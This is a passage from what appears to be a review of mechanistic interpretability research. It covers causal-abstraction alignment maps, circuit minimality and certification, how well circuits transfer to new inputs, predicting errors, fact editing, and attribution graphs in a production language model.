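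The smaller Pythia models never learn this task. Sutter and colleagues could still align the fully trained versions with the algorithm, though less accurately than before training. In the largest model, which began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. Networks that fail at the task don't meet the theorem's fifth condition, so in practice the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

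In one exception, the IIA for an algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed at around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think the reversible network was too small to learn this alignment, because the activations seemed to contain the object's identity.

The theorem proves only that a map exists, and the map it describes is an extreme case of overfitting. In the two-neuron example, the researcher had to choose the right result for each mixture of inputs separately, and the choice for (3, 2) didn't help with (5, 4). The proof therefore doesn't show whether a map learned from a limited sample would work on inputs outside that sample.

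Sutter and colleagues tested this on the indirect object task by training the map on one set of names and testing it on another. The IIA was low, so the map had evidently learned something about the particular names rather than a general way in which the model stores their order. But it had not merely memorised prompts, because the maps in the main experiments worked on prompts outside their training data. Sutter and colleagues leave the reason for this open. Researchers testing an alignment should hold back whole categories of input, such as certain names, and not just a random selection of prompts.

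### The reply from Geiger, Harding and Icard

Geiger, Harding and Icard define implementation in terms of causal abstraction, and they decline to tighten that definition in response. In their view, a causal explanation should let someone control a system and answer questions about what would have happened had things been different. A perfect alignment makes both possible, however strange the map. It also lets the researcher change one variable of the algorithm without disturbing the others. The three suggest reading the proof as a recipe for gaining such control.

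They argue that such an alignment lacks explanatory value. They find it hard to imagine what more we could ask for if we wanted to explain only one precisely defined behaviour of one network at one moment. But we usually see only a small sample of what a system does and want to know what it will do in other situations, including after further training. Most tasks are also open-ended, so nobody could list all their inputs.

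Their example is a child who succeeds at the hierarchical equality task with shapes and faces. If the child compares each pair and then compares the results, and can also tell an upward arrow from a downward one, we should expect the child to succeed with pairs of arrows too. If the child fails, we would conclude that the original test had not measured the ability we meant it to. An algorithmic explanation is useful because it supports such predictions. A map that assigns the right result to each familiar input separately gives no reason to expect anything about arrows.

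This seems a good account of why the strange alignments are unsatisfying. It is less clear that they count as implementation at all. A random network cannot work out who receives something in a sentence, so when an intervention on it produces the right name, that ability must come from the map. Geiger, Harding and Icard are also somewhat reassured by how hard these maps are to find, and write that even reversible networks with many layers could not learn them. That fits the results for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity, but the reversible networks did learn most of the other alignments, including several in random networks.

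### Should alignment maps be linear?

The simplest way to avoid the theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as the rotations in DAS. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends restrictions of this kind when the set of possible explanations is too flexible, and more interventions when redundant pathways cause the problem.

There is a reasonable case for the restriction. Attention heads and MLP layers begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can easily use information that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard say neuroscientists rely on a similar assumption, that if a linear decoder can extract information from neural activity, other parts of the brain can probably use it. The restriction also gave sensible results in the experiments on Pythia. In the largest model, the IIA with linear maps followed the model's own performance during training and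 came close to 100% only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to think the model stores the variable linearly, though they cannot justify the inference formally.

The definition of causal abstraction does not require linear maps, and networks compute non-linear functions, so there is no general reason for them to store everything linearly. Language models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and numbers along a helix. Whether these arrangements count as non-linear depends on the definition, since some researchers call a feature with several dimensions linear if it adds and scales in the right way. Such findings can also be uncertain. One group reported that a model trained to play the board game Othello represented the board non-linearly, but another group later read the board from its activations with linear methods.

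Researchers have used linear maps to extract variables for arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and many other tasks. Most of these studies assumed linearity without testing it, so they would have missed any variable that a network stores in some other way. Linear maps can also succeed misleadingly. In the Pythia experiments, their IIA was sometimes higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may have partly learned the task themselves.

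Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, but one who allows unrestricted maps can find any variable at all. Researchers who used probes faced much the same choice, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property that the model never uses. They proposed remedies such as measuring how much a probe can memorise or plotting its accuracy against its complexity, but never agreed on one. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case.

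An alignment that works with a simple map is less likely to be accidental. Linear maps are therefore a sensible default for showing that a network computes a variable, but failing to find a linear alignment is poor evidence that it doesn't.

### The search for the smallest circuit

Always choosing the smallest circuit would not settle every dispute, because circuits can tie, as two did in the network with components A and B. Ties may be less common in networks whose components differ, but the smallest circuit would still be hard to find, because a language model has too many subsets of components to check them all. Federico Adolfi and colleagues have studied the computational complexity of such searches, and Méloux and colleagues cite their results as a sign that mechanistic interpretability may face fundamental limits. Such results usually concern the hardest cases, so the search could be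 easier in trained networks.

Researchers can settle for a weaker kind of minimality. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four, and illustrate them with a network that has two inputs and six components. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the components are 1:

v₁ = x₂

v₂ = v₃ = x₁

v₄ = v₅ = x₁ XOR x₂

v₆ = 0

The pair v₂ and v₃ cancel out, as do v₄ and v₅, so the output is always x₂.

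| Type of minimality | What it requires of a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅ |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any set of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

The circuit v₁, v₂, v₃ passes a test that removes one component at a time, although v₂ and v₃ can be removed together without harming the circuit. The circuit v₂, v₄ has no unnecessary components, but it is twice as large as the smallest circuit and computes the answer in a different way.

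The number of tests needed to find a circuit depends on how minimal the circuit must be. Adolfi and colleagues devised a method, similar to binary search, that finds a quasi-minimal circuit in a network of n components with a number of tests proportional to the logarithm of n. Many discovery methods instead go through the components once and delete whatever the circuit can do without, which takes about n tests but still guarantees only a quasi-minimal circuit. Repeating this process until every remaining component is essential produces a locally minimal circuit and can take about n² tests. For 1,000 components, the three approaches take roughly ten, a thousand and a million tests.

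Even the smallest circuit may be a bad explanation. In the six-component network, changing any one component flips the output. Someone who believed that v₁ was the whole circuit would wrongly predict that changing v₂ has no effect. The correct circuit contains all six components, the largest number possible, if we judge by the same interventions that settled the case of A and B. A researcher therefore has to choose between a short account of the normal output and an account that also predicts the effects of interventions.

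### What provable and certified circuits guarantee

Hadad and colleagues also address a weakness of ordinary faithfulness scores, which is that they come from a finite sample of inputs. A circuit might match the network on every image in a test set and then diverge from it after a tiny change to one of them. They therefore look for circuits that come with a proof. Let f_G(z) be the network's output on input z, and f_C(z) the circuit's output when everything outside it has a fixed value. A circuit is input-robust if, for every z in a whole region around the test inputs:

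‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

Let δ be the largest difference the researcher will tolerate between the network's output and the circuit's. To prove that the difference never exceeds δ, the researcher joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then checks it with a verifier, a program that can prove statements about all the inputs in a region. On several standard image models, this method produced circuits with such proofs, while circuits from ordinary sampling methods stopped agreeing with the network under extremely small changes.

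A separate guarantee, patching robustness, covers the replacement values. The circuit must stay within δ of the network when the components outside it take any activations that some input in the region could produce. This makes the choice between zeros, averages and resampled values much less arbitrary.

Patching robustness narrows down the candidates more than input robustness does. In the network that computes A OR B, the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all input-robust with no error. But when X is 0, giving B the value it would have on the other input makes the circuit {A} output 1 while the network outputs 0, so {A} fails the patching test, and {B} fails for the same reason. The whole network always passes both tests, though, and with a looser tolerance δ, several smaller circuits may pass as well. The proofs also cover only which components a circuit includes, not what those components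 compute.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits that provably stay the same under any change, up to a certain size, to the dataset used to find them. Ordinarily, adding or removing a few examples can change the result. The method repeats the search on many randomly reduced versions of the dataset. It decides whether to include a component only if the results are consistent enough, and otherwise abstains. The resulting circuits were also smaller than those from ordinary discovery and reproduced the behaviour better on their own.

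This addresses the instability that other researchers found when they resampled prompts, but a stable answer need not be the only one. On the A OR B network, a method like ACDC that always tested A first would delete A and keep B, whatever the dataset. Its answer would be stable but would miss half of the mechanism. The guarantee also applies only to the dataset and the kinds of change that the researcher chose.

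### When non-uniqueness matters

Some competing explanations can be true together, such as the algorithms for hierarchical equality with and without a separate variable for the right pair. Two sets of directions that span the same subspace may also be different descriptions of the same thing. The definition of identifiability in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore lets researchers declare in advance which differences they will ignore.

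Incompatible explanations can be equally useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world with different quantities but make identical predictions. If two circuits both predict everything a researcher wants to know about a model, the researcher may have no practical reason to choose between them.

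The comparison works only while the predictions are identical. The circuits {A} and {B} make the same predictions about ordinary runs, but if someone believed the circuit was {A} and disabled A to stop the network from outputting 1, the network would still output 1. Candidates that agree on every tested prompt can also disagree about new ones. Non-uniqueness therefore matters most when someone wants to remove a behaviour or rely on an explanation in conditions where researchers haven't tested it.

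It also matters for claims about what a network does not do. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model that assesses loan applications uses the applicant's nationality. Finding one faithful circuit that doesn't use nationality is not enough, because another circuit that fits the evidence equally well might use it. The auditor needs to know that none of the circuits that fit the evidence use nationality, but doesn't need to identify which circuit is the true one.

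## Do circuits hold on new inputs and help people predict or change a model?

Researchers usually look for a circuit using prompts that follow a few templates. But an auditor who wants to know how a model assesses loan applications may have to deal with applications that don't follow any template. If a circuit describes how the model does a task in general, it should still hold when the wording or subject changes. It should also help people predict or change what the model does.

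### What an average can hide

Most discovery methods measure a component's effect on each prompt and average the results. Suppose half the prompts have the form "The capital of France is" and half have the form "France has its capital in". If a head raises the logit difference by 2 on the first form and lowers it by 2 on the second, its average effect is (2 − 2)/2 = 0, so a search would drop it even though it matters on every prompt. If three-quarters of the prompts have the first form, the average is 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1, and the head appears to help a little on every prompt. Reporting the spread of the effects would reveal the problem, since the standard deviation in the even mixture is 2.

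Averaging can also make two mechanisms look like one. Suppose head A adds 4 on the first form and nothing on the second, and head B does the reverse. Each has an average effect of 2, so a search would keep both. The circuit {A, B} would then reproduce the behaviour on every prompt, even though each prompt uses only one of the heads.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) created this situation deliberately. The researchers mixed equal numbers of prompts from two tasks and searched for a single circuit containing 5% of the model's edges. One mixture combined addition with entity binding, in which the model must recall which object is in which box. The table gives the faithfulness scores for Llama-3.1-8B.

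| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity binding circuit each fail on the other task's prompts, but the circuit from the mixture of the two tasks does well on both. Of the mixture circuit's edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. A high faithfulness score is therefore no evidence that a circuit is a single mechanism.

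### Different mechanisms within one task

A model might use several mechanisms even within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants of the same task. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit scored lower on the new variant than that variant's own circuit did, by more than sampling noise could explain. The table combines the results from three models.

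| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Some failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on that task but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth object. But any shortfall that exceeds the noise counts as a failure, even a small one. A one-way transfer may also only mean that one mechanism contains the other. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms.

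Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts before searching for circuits. They clustered prompts by which edges seemed to matter for each one, without using labels for the prompt variants. In all seven pairs of prompt variants, the two variants fell mostly into different clusters. But the clusters' circuits divided clearly between the variants in only four pairs, and random groups of prompts also produced a division in two. The method therefore seems more useful for suggesting differences than for establishing them.

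A circuit can also work on prompts where its supposed algorithm should fail. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested the indirect object circuit on prompts that mention Mary a second time before John gives her a drink, much like the ones Wang and colleagues had used to confuse the model. Both names are now repeated, so an algorithm that suppresses the repeated name has no basis for choosing between them. In another version, "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so suppressing the most repeated name would give the wrong answer. Yet the model reused the circuit's main components and mostly just added input edges. The original circuit also did not fail as expected, so the list of components held up better than the explanation of what they do.

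The same component may also do its job using different information. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method, ACC++, starts with the components that directly favour the answer. For each attention head involved, it finds the signals from earlier components that made the head attend where it did. It removes the most important signals one at a time until the head's attention falls below a threshold, then does the same for the earlier heads.

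On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters, depending on whether the right answer was the first or second name in the sentence. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by wording instead. One of GPT-2's name mover heads appeared in both clusters but received very different signals in each, which a circuit that lists only heads and edges would not show. When the answer was the second name, four earlier heads marked that name with a signal that the researchers' software labelled "second item in a parallel pair". The name mover relied on more general cues about sentence structure when the answer was the first name.

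A language model wrote and scored these labels, and only 63% of the signals in GPT-2 had labels that did better than chance when tested. The clusters don't depend on the labels. Franco and colleagues also traced prompts in four languages in a multilingual model. The circuits clustered first by the order of the names and then by language, so translated prompts shared some signals but not others. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, although there were only six language pairs to compare.

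### Phantom specialisation

Different circuits can implement the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues had models copy a word from earlier in a sequence of random words, and varied only how common the words were. They divided the words into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control set drawn from all four. They then ran ACDC on three samples from each of the five sets in five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

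The circuits appeared to specialise. Two circuits from the same band shared slightly more edges than two from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands, and only 15% of the edges in the model's circuits appeared in all five conditions.

The researchers then tested the edges that appeared in only one condition by adding them to the edges common to all five. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on the words that the added edges came from and by 0.733 on the other words. Adding the same number of random edges raised it by 0.010. Edges that seemed specific to rare words therefore helped almost as much with common ones. The researchers call this phantom specialisation, meaning that the circuits look different but there is no reliable evidence that they compute different things.

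Interchange interventions supported this conclusion. In the four larger models, transplanting activations between prompts from different bands gave the expected answer at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as transplanting them within a band. To check whether their tests could detect real specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt when they saw one cue and to answer from a memorised table when they saw another. Ablations confirmed that six of these transformers used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

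Even so, in the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92.1% accurate on common words, while circuits found with common words were only 71.7% accurate on rarer ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the circuits for rarer words being larger and containing most of the edges in the others. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, edges specific to one band again helped almost as much with the other bands, but the accuracy gap was reversed in four of the five models. Both tasks are simple, and the largest model has only 1.4 billion parameters.

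The overlap between two circuits is therefore a poor guide to whether they carry out the same computation, and testing each circuit on the other's prompts is more informative. The circuits for different bands in the largest Pythia model shared fewer edges (0.366) than the median in Rai and colleagues' study for pairs in which neither circuit transferred (0.45), though the two studies used different models and methods, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept their search settings fixed, so their result is compatible with Mahale's finding that circuits found with different settings got different prompts right.

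### Predicting errors on unfamiliar inputs

Transfer tests check whether a circuit still works on new prompts. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowledge of a mechanism can help people predict when the model will make a mistake. Geiger, Harding and Icard recommend studying how computational explanations relate to generalisation and prediction.

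Huang and colleagues studied five tasks, mostly with Llama-3-8B. Researchers already had a good account of the algorithm for two of them, finding the indirect object and deciding whether a price falls within a range. They had only a partial account for the other three, which were recalling facts, answering multiple-choice exam questions and following an instruction to withhold knowledge about Harry Potter. The team used distributed alignment search to locate the algorithm's variables on familiar prompts. They then changed details that should not affect the answer, such as the currency symbol, choosing changes that made the model less accurate.

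Their best method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows on the indirect object task:

1. Run the model on the unfamiliar prompt and record the activations that should show whether the answer is the first or second name.
2. Insert those activations into a run on a familiar prompt that the model answers correctly.
3. Check whether the model now gives the name in the position that the algorithm predicts.
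4. Repeat with other familiar prompts, and use the average result as the estimate of whether the model answered the unfamiliar prompt correctly.

If the transplanted activations don't reliably control the answer, the model probably failed to compute the variable on the unfamiliar prompt. Huang and colleagues compared this method, counterfactual simulation, with the probability the model gave its answer (its confidence) and with probes trained to recognise correct answers. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. It covers one change per task and uses the best versions of the confidence score and counterfactual simulation.

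| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Factual recall, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, added distraction | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
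| Withholding knowledge, rephrased prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and improved on earlier methods by 13.84% on average. Its advantage was smaller on familiar prompts. For example, an ordinary probe did better on familiar prompts in the price task, scoring 0.955 to counterfactual simulation's 0.907. The probe had evidently learned something that no longer helped when the currency changed.

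This is some of the best evidence that locating a causal variable has practical value, because the method could have failed on the new prompts. Its largest gains came on tasks with a well-understood algorithm. The exam questions range from algebra to international law and share little except their multiple-choice format, so the method had less of a shared mechanism to use. It also needs several extra runs for each prediction, and it predicts whether an answer is right rather than what the answer will be.

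Huang and colleagues also found that alignments with a higher interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) generally predicted the model's errors better, but this pattern no longer held when IIA was close to 100%. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. If two alignments have similar IIA, the team therefore suggests choosing the one that better predicts the model's errors.

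### Locating a fact and editing it

Editing the layer that recalls a fact seems a natural way to change that fact. Meng and colleagues located facts by causal tracing, in which they added noise to the name of the fact's subject and then restored the clean activations one location at a time.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing helps people choose where to edit a model. They edited facts at different layers and recorded how well each edit worked. The choice of layer alone explained an average of 58.5% of the variation in success. Adding the causal tracing results explained at most another 3.2%, so tracing gave almost no help in choosing the layer.

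They also tried versions of the editing problem that resembled tracing more closely. In one, the edit had to make the model give the correct answer when the subject's name was noisy. Tracing results were then positively related to editing success, but they still explained only about 3% of the variation in it. Editing five layers instead of one made little difference.

A simple example shows how both results can be correct. Suppose layer 1 adds 5 to the logit difference between "Paris" and "Berlin" on the capital prompt, and layer 2 adds nothing. Tracing correctly identifies layer 1 as the source of the answer. But an edit that subtracts 11 from either layer's contribution changes the total from 5 to −6, and the model answers "Berlin". An edit can therefore work at a layer that didn't contribute to the original answer. The results of Hase and colleagues show that the location found by tracing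 is a poor guide to where to edit, but they don't show that tracing found the wrong location.

Later work suggests that the kind of localisation matters. In 2024, Guo and colleagues compared several ways of choosing which components to retrain to remove or replace a fact. In some, they chose components by their effect on the output. In another, they chose the MLP layers that seemed to look up the fact. Edits to these layers held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in a different format, and further training was less likely to restore the original fact. Knowing the mechanism may therefore help with removing a piece of knowledge, even though an edit that only has to change one answer can be made almost anywhere.

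Results for steering are also mixed. Joshi and colleagues describe cases where a probe predicts a property accurately but steering along the same direction does not reliably change the behaviour. For other behaviours, such as refusal, researchers have found directions that do control them. So neither a probe's accuracy nor a component's measured effect is enough to establish how well a change to the model will work.

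### Attribution graphs in a production model

Most of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a different method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's commercial models. Individual neurons were too hard to interpret, so the researchers built a replacement model from more interpretable features.

They first trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each of its features reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated output of that MLP layer and every later one. For a particular prompt, they replaced the MLP layers with these features, kept the attention patterns from the original run, and added correction terms for the transcoder's errors. With the attention patterns and rescaling fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear, so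 the researchers could calculate these effects and draw them as an attribution graph. They then removed the parts of the graph that contributed little.

One example was the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". The graph suggested that the model had taken two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin.

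A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original, so the researchers tested it by intervening on Claude itself. They suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then output "Sacramento", as the two-step account predicts when the intermediate state is changed to California. This test is much like an interchange intervention. It is good evidence that the model can use the state to choose the capital, though it doesn't show how much of the original answer came through the direct route.

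The graphs also take the attention patterns as given, so they cannot explain why a head attended to "Dallas". Franco and colleagues used ACC++ to address that kind of question, tracing the same prompt in Gemma-2 2B. They found that a late MLP layer wrote a signal at the final word that made a particular head attend to "Dallas", and that this head then moved information about Austin to the end of the prompt. ACC++ does not explain what caused the MLP layer to write that signal. Because the two groups studied different models, neither trace can confirm the other.

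Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples came from these successes. Even for those prompts, they thought the graphs captured only a small part of what the model was doing. That success rate is good enough for researchers who can choose which prompts to study, but it would seriously limit an auditor who has to explain the model's decision on a particular loan application.
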